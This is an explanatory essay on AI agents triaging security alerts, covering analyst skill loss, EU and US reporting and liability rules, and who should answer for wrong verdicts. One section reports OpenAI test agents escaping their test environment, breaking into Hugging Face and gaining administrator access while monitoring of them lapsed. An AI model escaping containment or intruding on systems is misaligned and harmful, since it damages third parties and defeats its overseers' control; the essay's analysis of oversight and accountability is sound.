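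Whoever designs the report still has to decide what counts as relevant. If an agent can read sign-in logs but not mailbox rules, its report on a suspicious login should include that limitation. If no one has thought of mailbox rules, the report will look complete even though the agent never checked them.

### Losing the skill to disagree

All of these remedies assume that analysts could judge the alert correctly if they made the effort. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge questioned a similar assumption about industrial plants in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automated what they could and left operators the rest, which was often the hardest work. Operators also had to watch the automatic system and take over when it failed.

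She argued that automation removes the practice operators need for this role. They lose skills they rarely use, along with their detailed sense of what the process is doing. Yet they have to take over when something has gone wrong, which may demand more skill than normal operation. The first operators to supervise an automated plant could draw on their experience of running it manually, but their successors would lack that experience.

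Junior analysts learn what is normal on a network partly by closing hundreds of harmless alerts. If an agent closes those alerts, the analysts see fewer cases, and only the ones the agent could not settle. A SOC can still run well for years by relying on the judgement of analysts who learned before the agent was introduced.

The comparison has limits, because a plant operator may have minutes to take over, whereas many investigations allow time to consult a colleague or read documentation. Analysts can also learn from language models. One security chief interviewed for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* uses one to write training exercises for different skill levels and reports that new staff learn the job much faster. An engineer said that junior analysts could ask a searchable assistant their questions, which gave senior staff more time for other work. The juniors may get quicker answers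 this way but hear less of how an experienced colleague thinks through a doubtful case.

The strongest statement about lost skill in those interviews came from an analyst who predicted a generation of staff completely dependent on language models, and compared the future SOC to a population that can no longer read a paper map. The analyst was not describing a decline that anyone had recorded.

In studies of analysts at work, Singh and colleagues counted what the analysts asked a model, and Banstola and colleagues recorded what they kept from an agent's reports. Neither group retested the analysts without assistance after months of use. One analyst at the university reported no longer working tickets without the agent. That shows dependence, but the analyst might still have been able to do the work unaided as well as before.

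To find out whether working with an agent erodes its analysts' skill, a SOC could test them on known cases before introducing the agent and again on new cases every few months. It would need to compare them with similar analysts who kept working without the agent, since people also improve with experience and forget for other reasons. New recruits would need a separate comparison because they may never acquire the skill that their experienced colleagues risk losing.

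Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period each shift, or having them practice on a simulator if that was impractical. In a SOC, analysts could work a few tickets each shift without the agent. The tickets in a judge-first sample would also serve this purpose, provided the analysts gathered the evidence themselves.

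## Who answers for a wrong verdict under law and contract?

A regulator, customer or court may demand an explanation when a verdict proves wrong, even where an analyst can no longer do the work unaided. Most of the duties these parties can enforce fall on organisations rather than on the person who closed the ticket.

In two invented cases, a European cloud company buys a detector and an agent from a software vendor and pays a managed security service provider to run them. In the first, the detector flags a login to the accountant's account from Singapore at nine on a Monday. The agent attributes the login to travel and closes the alert, the provider's analyst approves the closure, and a thief downloads the payroll file. The provider discovers the mistake a week later. In the second, the software misclassifies a maintenance job as an attack and isolates the servers behind the company's main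 service, so customers cannot use it for 45 minutes.

### From the analyst to the board

The EU's main cybersecurity law is the NIS2 Directive, which member countries apply through their own legislation. It requires "essential" and "important" organisations to take appropriate and proportionate security measures, including incident handling (EUR-Lex). Under Article 20, their management bodies must approve and oversee these measures and take training. Countries must also make it possible to hold management bodies liable if the organisation breaches its duty to take these measures.

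DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, describes this as personal accountability for board members. NCSC Ireland's *Cyber Governance Management Boards* likewise tells directors they are explicitly accountable for managing cyber risk. But one wrongly closed alert does not prove a breach of the duty in Article 21, because reasonable measures still miss some attacks. In the payroll case, a regulator would have more reason to ask whether the board approved a system that lets an agent close login alerts, and whether anyone measured how many attacks it missed.

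The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2690* (2024) sets more detailed rules for cloud companies, managed security providers and several other digital businesses. Management, or an accountable person with authority over risks, must accept any risk that remains after the organisation has taken its measures. A rule that lets software miss up to 2% of malicious alerts creates such a risk. If an engineer set that limit alone, perhaps nobody with the authority to accept the risk has done so.

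The same regulation requires at least one person, usually the security chief, to report directly to management on security. So far, security chiefs have been held personally liable more clearly for concealment than for misjudgement. In 2022, a US jury convicted Uber's former security chief, Joe Sullivan, for hiding from federal regulators that data had been stolen.

The analyst has no separate reporting duty under these rules, even if they deserve blame for signing a wrong verdict. An employer may discipline an analyst for carelessness, but it must give detection and response roles to "competent employees", so an untrained analyst's mistake may also be evidence against the employer.

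### Does a person have to read the alarm?

The Commission's regulation favours automated monitoring wherever feasible and requires organisations to run it so as to minimise false positives and false negatives. When an alarm fires, organisations must ensure a "qualified and appropriate response" in good time. They must also judge suspicious events against preset criteria and reclassify them when new information appears.

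None of this expressly requires a person to examine every alarm. A deferral rule, as a set of criteria fixed in advance, could meet that part of the regulation. An organisation that never revisits closed alerts would find the duty to reclassify harder to meet. Independent reviewers must also check the organisation's approach to security, and staff who do this must be outside the line of authority of the people they review. A provider's SOC manager could not meet that requirement by checking their own team's closures.

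US guidance similarly lets organisations choose who or what contains an incident. The examples that the National Institute of Standards and Technology published with its Cybersecurity Framework in 2024 include containment by software, by responders who choose the action, and by an outside provider.

### Three reporting clocks

An organisation that discovers an attack may have to report it to several authorities, and a different judgement starts each deadline.

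| Rule | Deadline | Judgement that starts it |
|---|---|---|
| NIS2, Article 23 | Early warning in 24 hours, notification in 72, and a final report within a month of the notification | A significant incident has occurred |
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Article 33 | 72 hours where feasible | A security incident has compromised personal data |
| US Form 8-K, Item 1.05 | Four business days | The incident is material |

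Under NIS2, an incident is significant if it causes, or could cause, severe disruption or financial loss to the organisation, or considerable damage to others. *NIS 2 Directive Preamble 101 to 110* lists factors to consider in the initial assessment, including the importance of the affected systems and the organisation's experience with similar incidents. That experience can mislead analysts, as it misled those who dismissed an alert because earlier alerts of the same type had been false.

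Under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, an organisation need not report a breach that is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk, but stolen payroll data would normally pose such a risk. The same theft might not be significant under NIS2 if it caused little financial loss and did not threaten the cloud service. An analyst's verdict of "malicious" therefore does not determine which reports the organisation must make.

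The American rule applies to companies that report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). As the National Law Review explains, an incident is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important to an investment decision. That judgement needs financial and legal knowledge that a SOC seldom has.

The company cannot indefinitely postpone deciding whether an incident is material. Hunton's *SEC Finalizes Cybersecurity Disclosure Requirements* (2023) quotes the instruction that companies must decide "without unreasonable delay after discovery of the incident". If managers found the payroll theft material on a Wednesday, the disclosure form would be due the following Tuesday, barring a public holiday. Missing facts don't extend the deadline, because the company can say what it does not yet know and amend the form later.

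Some companies disclose an incident under Item 8.01, a voluntary category, before deciding whether it is material. They must still decide, according to an SEC official's statement (SEC, 2024). In a National Law Review count starting in April 2024, 26 of the 41 companies that disclosed new incidents used Item 8.01, and 15 used Item 1.05, the category for material incidents. The count does not show whether the companies chose the right category.

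The EU's 72-hour deadline for reporting data breaches may change. On 21 October 2026, EU governments agreed a negotiating position, which the Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026). According to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026), the position would extend the deadline to 96 hours and require reports only of breaches likely to pose a high risk to people. Negotiations cannot begin until the European Parliament adopts its own position, as Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026) noted in late November. The 72-hour rule applies until a change becomes law.

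### Is an organisation "aware" when only a model knows?

Both European deadlines run from when the organisation becomes aware. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, says in its *Guidelines 9/2022 on personal data breach notification under GDPR* (2023) that an organisation is aware when it has a "reasonable degree of certainty" that a security incident has compromised personal data. It may first investigate for a short period without counting as aware. In one of the EDPB's examples, a company detects a possible intrusion and checks its systems. It is clearly aware once it confirms that someone has compromised personal data.

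The industry association DIGITALEUROPE asked for the same test under NIS2 in *Optimising NIS2 risk management and reporting compliance* (2024). The Commission's regulation, adopted two months later, explains awareness in almost the same words.

By this standard, a detector's flag alone does not usually make an organisation aware of a breach. At Axelsson's small site, an alert from a good detector had about a 2% chance of being correct, which is far below reasonable certainty. The flag can still create a duty to investigate. The EDPB tells organisations to act on "any initial alert" and expects the first checks to finish soon afterwards in most cases. If an organisation is slow to act and a breach did occur, a regulator may treat the delay as a failure to notify.

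In the payroll case, a deadline counted from the detector's flag would have passed at nine on Thursday, before anyone at the company or the provider knew of the theft. If the provider instead confirms the theft the following Monday and tells the company at four that afternoon, the company has until four on Thursday to notify the data protection authority. It may still have to explain the week's delay, because the GDPR also requires measures for establishing promptly whether a breach has occurred. The EDPB treats failure to notify and inadequate security as separate infringements, so a company that notifies on time can still face a penalty for learning of the breach too late.

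A harder case arises when an agent finds the stolen file at two on a Saturday morning and writes a correct, well-supported report that nobody opens until Monday. The EDPB's text, which has changed little since 2018, does not address this situation.

There is a good argument that the deadline runs from Saturday. The organisation chose to have software investigate, and the evidence would have convinced a person who read it. If awareness required a person to open the report, an organisation could delay its deadline by leaving reports unread. On the other hand, the EDPB expects information about security events to reach a responsible person. Agents sometimes invent evidence, so an organisation might reasonably want someone to check a report before relying on it.

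The argument for counting from Saturday is stronger if the organisation lets the agent act on its verdicts. An organisation that lets an agent disable accounts because it trusts the agent's findings would struggle to argue that those findings did not give it reasonable certainty. One that treats every report as a lead for an analyst has a better case, provided an analyst reads the reports soon. An organisation that wants to avoid the dispute can count from the agent's report.

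Waiting to assess the full risk before notifying is risky in either case. Wyrick Robbins' *5 key takeaways from the EDPB's final guidelines*, a law firm's summary of the EDPB's companion guidance, warns that companies probably cannot delay the 72-hour clock while they do so. Under NIS2, notification alone does not increase an organisation's liability, which removes one reason to hesitate.

Financial firms follow a different sequence under DORA, an EU law. The rules published by the Council of the EU set the deadline for the first notice from when the firm classifies an incident as major. Misjudging an incident's severity can therefore delay the report even when the SOC has correctly recognised the attack.

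### When the provider finds out first

Under the GDPR, a controller is the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor is one that handles the data on the controller's behalf. A security provider that reads a customer's logs will often be a processor, because logs can contain personal data. When the processor becomes aware of a breach, it must tell the controller "without undue delay". It does not have to assess the risk to people first, because that is the controller's job.

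The EDPB considers that, in principle, the controller becomes aware of a breach when the processor informs it. If the provider's analyst confirms the theft on Monday and tells the company on Wednesday, the company's 72 hours start on Wednesday, and the provider has to justify the two-day delay. The law sets no fixed deadline for the provider to notify the company, so the EDPB recommends prompt notice and suggests that the contract require it.

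The contract can also authorise the provider to file the report with the authority, but the company remains legally responsible for notification. Managed security providers have their own NIS2 duties, so a serious incident in the provider's service could require a separate report.

### A false alarm that becomes an incident

Reporting rules can also apply to the wrongful shutdown, even though there was no attacker. Under the Commission's regulation, an incident at a cloud company is significant if the service is completely unavailable for more than 30 minutes. The invented company's customers lost service for 45 minutes, so the company would have to send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the incident. The exemption for scheduled maintenance does not cover an unplanned automatic isolation.

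Incidents that are not reportable alone become reportable together if they have the same apparent root cause, at least two occur within six months, and their combined direct cost exceeds €500,000 or 5% of annual turnover, whichever is lower. For a company with a turnover of €5 million, the limit is €250,000. If the same faulty rule caused two 20-minute shutdowns within six months, and each cost €150,000, the company would have to report them. A company that isolates machines first and checks afterwards has to include this possibility in its cost estimates.

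A shutdown can also be a personal data breach, because the GDPR covers accidental loss of access as well as theft. In the EDPB's examples, a hospital's loss of access to critical patient data could require notification because it may put lives at risk, but a media company's inability to send newsletters for a few hours probably would not.

### Does the EU AI Act require human oversight?

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight only for high-risk systems. A system can qualify as high-risk if its use is on the law's list, reproduced in SpringLex's *Annex III High-risk AI systems referred to in Article 6(2)* (2024). The list covers safety components of critical infrastructure, including digital infrastructure. However, Recital 55, a passage explaining the law's purpose, says components intended solely for cybersecurity should not count as safety components.

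The European Commission has kept this distinction in draft guidelines, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*. The Commission gives a system that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre as an example of high-risk AI, because it directly protects the building and people. A tool that only triages security alerts for that centre would normally fall outside the infrastructure category, so the oversight duty would not apply to it on that basis.

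Some security tools could still be high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex I* (2026) cover AI that is itself a regulated product, or a safety component of one, where the product needs a third-party check. Digital Watch's *AI cybersecurity in devices deemed high-risk by European Commission* reports an earlier Commission interpretation that AI cybersecurity components of wireless devices could qualify as high-risk. That interpretation predates the application of the high-risk rules, and the final guidelines may differ on this point.

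Annex III also includes systems that employers use to monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour. An insider-threat detector that a SOC uses to find stolen accounts may fall outside that category. If managers started using its scores to judge employees, the company would have a much weaker claim that the tool serves only cybersecurity.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The law's recent amendments were adopted on 29 June 2026, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*. The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026).

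### When software suspends someone's account

A person locked out by software may also have a right under Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on the person. Exceptions include decisions necessary for a contract, but the organisation must then at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

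Suspending the accountant's account for ten minutes would probably not be significant enough. Suspending a delivery driver's account for a month could be, because the driver may lose all income from that work. Significance depends on the effect on the person, whether or not the security verdict is correct.

A decision can still fall under Article 22 of the GDPR even if a person reviews it. In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated after its systems detected suspected fraud. Uber argued that staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that the company had not shown their involvement to be much more than symbolic. An employer would have a similarly weak defence if its analyst approved an agent's suspensions without examining the evidence.

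### Regulators' decisions on neglected alerts

The UK's Information Commissioner's Office has penalised companies for mishandling security alerts. In 2022, it fined the contractor Interserve £4.4 million over an attack that began with a phishing email. Antivirus software quarantined the malware and raised an alert, but Interserve did not investigate thoroughly, and the attacker still had access.

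The ICO's 2025 decision on the outsourcing company Capita concerned a delayed response. A high-priority alert appeared within ten minutes of the initial breach. Capita aimed to respond to such alerts within one hour, but it took 58 hours to isolate the affected device. Attackers stole data on about 6.6 million people. The ICO found that Capita's SOC was understaffed and fined two of the group's companies £14 million in total.

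In both cases the detector had worked correctly, and the ICO fined companies, not analysts. It did not have to decide whether a single misreading was negligent, because each company had wider security weaknesses. It is therefore still unclear how a regulator would treat a well-run SOC whose agent made a rare and reasonable mistake. In Capita's case, one of the two fined companies handled pension data for other organisations, which shows that a processor can itself be fined.

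### What contracts leave with the customer

A company that loses money because of a missed attack may try to recover it from its suppliers. Standard terms make this difficult. CrowdStrike, a security vendor, states in its terms that it does not guarantee to find all threats in a customer's systems, and that the customer will not hold it responsible for those it misses. A customer with such a contract could not easily claim compensation just because the detector missed an attack.

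Liability caps limit the damages a customer can recover from a successful claim. Suppose the cloud company pays its security provider €200,000 a year, the contract caps damages at one year's fees, and the payroll theft costs €3 million. Even if the provider admits that its analyst was careless, the company can recover at most €200,000, unless an exception to the cap applies.

A dispute between CrowdStrike and Delta Air Lines has tested such limits on liability. In July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's detection software crashed millions of Windows computers. Delta put its losses at about $500 million, while CrowdStrike said its contract capped any liability in the single-digit millions. In May 2025, a judge in Georgia allowed Delta to pursue claims including gross negligence. The ruling shows that a cap may not settle a dispute if the customer alleges something worse than an ordinary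 mistake, though the judge did not decide who was right. The case also involved defective software rather than a wrong verdict on an alert.

Under the Commission's regulation, companies should include adequate security clauses in contracts with direct suppliers. For a SOC, useful details include who may close an alert without review, how quickly the provider must report a suspected breach, and whether the customer can inspect the agent's searches after a mistake. A contract can also entitle the customer to compensation, but the customer still answers to its own regulator for its legal duties.

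## Where should responsibility for the verdict sit?

An organisation is usually responsible for a wrong verdict under law and contract, but neither settles who should reach the verdict. Some people want an analyst to decide every case, and others want the system to decide while people audit it. A compromise divides the work by how much harm an action could do and how easily someone could undo it. Some also think that whoever designed the arrangement should answer for it, no matter who closed the ticket. Many public advocates of these positions work for companies that sell one of the arrangements.

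### An analyst for every verdict

Dan Petrillo, a vice president at the security company BlueVoyant, argues in Rowe's *AI in the SOC* that full autonomy is the wrong goal. He says autonomous systems require organisations to "trade human judgement and accountability for AI that is still maturing". BlueVoyant sells security services that combine analysts with AI, so it gains if customers agree.

His best example is missing evidence. Suppose a firewall update changes the log format, the program that reads the logs breaks, and months of records never reach the SIEM. An agent that searches for those records finds nothing, and agents in Tsegai and colleagues' tests often closed attack alerts after empty searches. An analyst who knows how busy that firewall normally is may realise the logs are broken. Software can also check for missing logs, but only if somebody thought to set up the check.

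Unfamiliar attacks strengthen the case for analysts, and the way errors spread strengthens it further. A tired analyst who misreads a travel alert gets one ticket wrong, and a colleague may judge the next one correctly. An agent that misreads the same alert may repeat the mistake on every similar ticket until an engineer notices, and an attacker who finds the error can exploit it repeatedly.

Another argument for leaving the verdict with a person rests on accountability. "Decisions in security operations carry accountability, and that accountability cannot be transferred," says Keven Knight, chief executive of Talion Cyber Security, in Professional Security Magazine. He is quoted in an article by an executive of Strike48, which promotes AI agents for SOCs and has its own reason to reassure analysts that agents will not replace them. Knight may well be right that nobody can pass the blame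 to a tool, but that alone does not show that a person must decide every case.

Petrillo himself does not insist on an analyst behind every verdict. He would let AI reduce false positives during triage, and he accepts that security teams already automate many routine cases. Discarding an alert as a false positive is a verdict, so anyone who wants an analyst behind every verdict has to object to software doing this too, and would need enough analysts to do the work.

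### A system that decides while people audit it

Help Net Security's *I underestimated how fast security teams would trust AI to act*, an essay written on behalf of the agent vendor Exaforce, disputes the common belief that AI can summarise alerts but should not act on them. It describes teams that start by approving each of the agent's recommendations, then let it act alone, within limits they set, on types of alert where it has built a good record. The agent records every step so that people can audit its reasoning.

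Exaforce's example is Invisible Technologies, a customer with a small security team. In one case, the agent traced suspicious activity on a cloud account to a residential internet address, which belonged to a shared workspace that employees used. The company's average investigation time fell by 95%. The essay gives no figure for missed attacks, so the example shows that the system saves time but not that its verdicts are safe.

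Sophos works at a much larger scale, with more than 60,000 customers for its managed detection service. Aaron Bugal, one of its security executives, told PCQuest that autonomous functions review, resolve and close more than half of the company's cases. Uncertain cases go through further analysis and may reach a senior analyst. Bugal considers it especially important to check completed investigations during the first 90 to 180 days of a deployment.

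The best argument for auditing is that it gives analysts more time for each alert they check. Suppose ten analysts each have six hours a day to read alerts, and 3,000 alerts arrive daily. If they read them all, they have 72 seconds for each. If they audit only 120, they have half an hour for each, enough to question the owner of a machine and look for evidence the agent missed. They would also learn how often the system is wrong, which they cannot learn by approving 3,000 reports in a hurry.

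Consistency matters too. Without a set procedure, the analysts Kersten and colleagues studied varied widely in how many of the alerts worth escalating they recognised. An agent's results can also vary between runs, but engineers can rerun it on known cases and correct its instructions for every later alert, which takes less time than retraining ten people.

Auditing a small sample of closed alerts mostly protects the next customer or the next month's payroll. The organisation would have to accept most of the losses from wrong closures while it learned from the sample.

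### How fast intruders move

Those who want software to decide often argue that people are now too slow. CrowdStrike (2026) reports that criminal intruders in 2025 took an average of 29 minutes to move to another system after first getting in, 65% faster than the year before. The shortest such "breakout time" was 27 seconds, and in one intrusion the intruder began moving data out within four minutes.

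Some criminal groups break in and then hand their access to another group, which may deploy ransomware. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that in investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, the median time before this handover fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Kutscher therefore advises security teams to treat routine malware alerts as urgent warnings of a second intrusion.

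Both companies sell tools or services for responding quickly, though their figures come from intrusions they handled or tracked themselves. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports that the kind of handover behind the 22-second figure appeared in only 9% of Mandiant's 2025 investigations. The time has fallen partly because the first group now installs the second group's tools during the original break-in. After 22 seconds the second group is ready to start, but it has not necessarily done any damage.

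An analyst who starts at once and takes ten minutes can still beat an intruder who needs 29 minutes, but not if the alert first waits half an hour in a queue. Waiting is often the larger part of the delay, as it was in Capita's 58-hour response. No analyst has a realistic chance against the intruder who needs only 27 seconds. Even an agent that investigates in 13 seconds, like one in Tsegai and colleagues' comparison, would have to be able to act without asking for approval.

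Other intruders are slow. The median time to detect an intrusion rose from 11 to 14 days in Mandiant's 2025 cases, and it was 122 days for both espionage and North Korean workers who had got IT jobs inside companies. A ten-minute delay while an analyst reviews an alert makes no difference to the outcome of a four-month intrusion. The outcome depends on whether anyone recognises the attack, and closing an alert hastily makes that less likely.

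The speed argument therefore supports giving software authority to contain a suspected attack. It is a much weaker reason to let software dismiss one, because closing an alert in 13 seconds does not slow an intruder. Automatic closure can shorten the queue so that analysts reach real attacks sooner, but that benefit depends on the closures being correct.

### Who recognised the Hugging Face intrusion?

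In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to a Reuters report in Republic World's *OpenAI Misses Week‑Long Breach as Rogue AI Agent Hacks Company Systems*, Hugging Face co-founder Thomas Wolf said the intrusion lasted from Saturday 11 July to Monday 13 July. Accounts that give four days or more also count the agents' activity before they reached Hugging Face.

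Software detected the attack first, according to the defenders. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the company used language models to triage its security records and separate real signals from the daily noise. Correlating several of those signals flagged the compromise. A later statement, quoted in Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility*, describes thousands of weak signals across several systems, with the successful path "hidden inside the noise" of the failed ones.

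Rob T. Lee, who co-wrote a post-mortem that the Hugging Face team reviewed, writes in an article for the SANS Institute that each of the attacker's early probes fell below the thresholds for escalation. An analyst who judged each one separately could have closed them all for sensible reasons and missed the attack. This is a serious problem for case-by-case review, because the evidence lay in the pattern across cases.

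But recognising an attack doesn't stop it. Kaspersky's *Lessons from the Hugging Face breach caused by OpenAI agents* says the correlation engine detected the attack but failed to get the operators' attention. Security controls had also blocked many attempts over several days without anyone reacting. Kaspersky sells security products and was commenting from outside, but its account fits the remedy Hugging Face chose, which was to change its alerting so that a serious signal pages a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

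Hugging Face did not say in its disclosure when the software raised the alarm or when a person first read it, so the delay is unknown. The agents gained administrator access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. If the alarm came early in that period, paging someone might have limited the damage, just as an earlier response in Minneapolis might have helped Target.

Software also did most of the reconstruction afterwards. Hugging Face ran analysis agents over more than 17,000 recorded events and finished in hours what it says would usually take days. SANS Institute's *Stop Freaking Out and Start Fixing Things*, an account of a panel on the incident, reports that the work took about one day instead of three or four. The team had first tried commercial models, but the providers' safety filters could not distinguish a defender from an attacker and blocked the attack data, so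 the team switched to an open model on its own machines. A SOC that relies on a hosted model for verdicts could lose access to them in the same way in the middle of an attack.

The incident makes automated detection look better than it is in one respect. Nobody had told the agents to be stealthy, so they were loud and repetitive, as the panel pointed out. An intruder who made three careful moves instead of thousands of clumsy ones would have given the software much less to correlate.

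### Dividing the work by consequence

Sasha Slankamenac, an architect at the technology company Dariel, argues in IT-Online for giving an agent less authority as its actions become harder to reverse or affect more of the business. It could gather evidence or isolate one laptop with little or no approval. Some actions with wider effects would need a person's approval, and others would be forbidden. He says that requiring approval at every step brings back the delay that automation was supposed to remove, and he would rather people used their judgement to set the policy and thresholds.

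He also wants the organisation to enforce these limits through permissions instead of instructions. An engineer can tell an agent never to disable an administrator's account without approval, and it will probably comply. But if the limit matters, the agent's own account should not have permission to disable administrator accounts. Permissions also help with answerability, because somebody granted each one and a reviewer can find out who.

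The proposal's great strength is that it lets a system act before anyone is sure what happened. Bugal describes temporary measures at Sophos that stop a suspicious process from spreading or a user from opening new sessions while the investigation continues. The accountant might lose access for ten minutes while an analyst phones them, and the verdict stays "uncertain" until they answer.

Slankamenac expects business leaders to decide which processes can tolerate immediate action, and to accept that perhaps 1% or 2% of those actions will be mistakes. Even the 2% target is strict. Suppose 1% of alerts come from attacks and the agent recognises 90% of them. To keep mistakes to 2% of its actions, it could act on only about one in 5,400 harmless alerts. The cost rule for an office laptop would allow far more errors, so leaders who insist on 2% may be letting attacks through to avoid mistaken actions.

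Sorting actions by whether someone can undo them can make closing a ticket look safer than it is. Anyone can reopen the ticket, but if the alert was real, an attacker may already have stolen a payroll file, which nobody can take back. Slankamenac would let an agent close obvious false positives with the reason on record, which is reasonable where the evidence is strong, but the classification has to account for what happens if the closure is wrong. By that measure, dismissing an alert on the payroll server may need more human attention than isolating a laptop.

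### Answering for the design

On the remaining view, the earlier choices of managers and vendors matter more than who clicks "resolved". Managers decide how many analysts to hire, which logs to keep and how many missed attacks to accept. Vendors choose training data, default thresholds and what their models will refuse to do. These choices largely determine how often a verdict will be wrong, and the people who made them are the ones who can change them.

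OpenAI's part in the July incident illustrates this, because the company was responsible for monitoring its own agents. Two people familiar with the investigation told Reuters that OpenAI did not realise its agents had caused the incident until Hugging Face published its account on 16 July. OpenAI said the Reuters report contained inaccuracies but did not identify them. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) reports that the company acknowledged in its post-mortem that "some early signals identified in our report should have triggered an earlier response".

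OpenAI also said that it had run these tests without the safeguards it normally uses for released models, such as monitoring a model's written reasoning, and that these would probably have flagged the behaviour. Jake Williams, who advises clients through IANS, called the lack of further monitoring "nothing short of negligence", since OpenAI's security team already knew the agents were exploiting one of its systems. The failure came from people's decisions about what to monitor, made before there was any alert for an analyst to misread.

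Later evidence supports the same conclusion. The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* reports that an independent researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, found signs of probing from as early as 13 May. In his view, OpenAI missed a chance to prevent the July attack when it failed to detect this earlier activity. Researchers who reviewed his evidence said it did not show a successful breach in May.

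Holding designers responsible has drawbacks too. A vendor that had to pay for every missed attack would have a strong reason to escalate anything doubtful. Alahmadi and colleagues' interviewees said some outside providers already do this. The vendor also cannot know local facts, such as that the accountant is in Singapore. A fair division might make vendors responsible for meeting the error rates they claim and keeping records that can be inspected, and make customers responsible for supplying local facts and acting on alarms.

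The division of responsibility is still largely undecided for AI agents. Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), which Lee co-wrote, lists liability as an unresolved question. Lee says it also recommends that every organisation give its agents named human owners and authorise someone in advance to shut them down. An owner would be someone to ask about a bad verdict. The accountant's employer had no one to ask when the out-of-office script closed the ticket.

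### The responsibility gap

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias raised a deeper objection to blaming designers. We normally hold people responsible for what a machine does if they had control over it, meaning that they knew enough about how it would behave and could have chosen otherwise. A machine that keeps learning in use can behave in ways that its makers and operators could not have predicted, and Matthias argued that blaming them would then be unjust. In his view, society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept that traditional ideas of responsibility leave nobody to blame for some of the harm.

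In the case of the stolen payroll file, the model's developers never chose to dismiss a login from Singapore. The engineer who connected the agent to the SOC's tools did not foresee this mistake, and the manager who approved it has never read a login record. If the agent closed the ticket alone, no person made the decision that turned out to be wrong.

The gap looks narrower given what these people did know. The manager could easily predict that the agent would miss some attacks, though not which ones. If tests showed a miss rate of 2% and the manager still approved the system, the manager chose to accept that risk for everyone whose data was in the file. If nobody tested it, someone chose to use an untested system. Either choice can be reasonable or careless, and the person who made it can be asked to defend it.

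A real gap remains when the organisation tested carefully but the detector still made a kind of error that no sensible test would have revealed. Blaming anyone for such an error would be unfair. But interpretive responsibility includes explaining and correcting a verdict as well as taking the blame, and an organisation can owe an explanation and compensation even if everyone acted well. Matthias's argument is much stronger against blame than against these duties.

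### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that when a complex automated system fails, blame often falls on the nearest human operator, who may have had little control over it. She compared the operator to the front of a car, which crumples to protect the people inside, because the operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

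One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but a light on the control panel suggested it was closed, because the light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. Much of the blame went to the operators, who had acted on misleading information from equipment they had not designed.

An analyst who approves an agent's closures can end up in the same position. Suppose each of the ten analysts at the SOC with 3,000 alerts a day must sign 300 reports in six hours. If a proper check takes five minutes, an analyst can check 72 and has no time for the other 228. When one of those 228 proves to be the payroll theft, the ticket shows that a qualified person approved the closure but doesn't name the manager who set the workload.

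Elish's idea does not excuse every operator. An analyst who had an hour, saw a forwarding rule that sent the accountant's mail to a stranger, and closed the case anyway had real control and used it badly. Calling that analyst a crumple zone would hide an ordinary mistake. It is difficult to tell such a case from one where the analyst had no real control, because the tickets look identical afterwards.

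### Testing whether a signature is real control

Matthias's conditions for responsibility offer a way to tell the two cases apart. A signature on a machine-written report reflects control if the analyst:

- could see the evidence, including which searches the agent had not made;
- had the time and skill to reach a different verdict;
- could reject the report without being punished for slowing the queue;
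- could change what happened next by rejecting it.

A SOC could test whether analysts' signatures are a working safeguard by putting 50 wrong closures, based on known attacks, into the normal flow of reports. The safeguard works if analysts catch 45, but if they catch only three, a signature shows little more than that an analyst was there to sign. It would then be like the light at Three Mile Island, which showed that a command had been sent but not whether it had any effect.

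Analysts at the university SOC often changed the agent's uncertain and malicious verdicts, so their signatures on those reports were more than a formality. They accepted all of its benign verdicts, and only planted attacks could show whether this was also true of those reports.

A weak signature still has some value. It gives a customer a name to ask for, and some people work more carefully when their name is on the result. But a named owner of the closure rule would be at least as good a contact for the customer, and could also change the rule.

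### Where the positions part

Much of the disagreement depends on whether an organisation can record the context that only its people now know. The earlier evidence implies that it can record most routine facts, because nearly everything Moosmann and colleagues' participants asked for was already in the logs or the asset database. Those who want analysts to decide can answer that the remaining cases are the dangerous ones. A record of approved travel goes out of date, and an attacker can read it. An analyst who finds the record odd can call someone, even a person no engineer thought to list in the system.

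Case-by-case approval must also catch errors to be worthwhile. The evidence suggests that people correct many unnecessary alarms but may miss attacks that a machine has already dismissed, although nobody has measured how often this happens with SOC agents. The best argument for such approval is that most organisations have tried only a poor form of it, in which a hurried person reads the machine's conclusion first. Reviewers might do much better if they judged each case before seeing the verdict, had enough time and were regularly tested with planted attacks. Even catching half of the wrong closures would halve the number of missed attacks among the cases reviewed.

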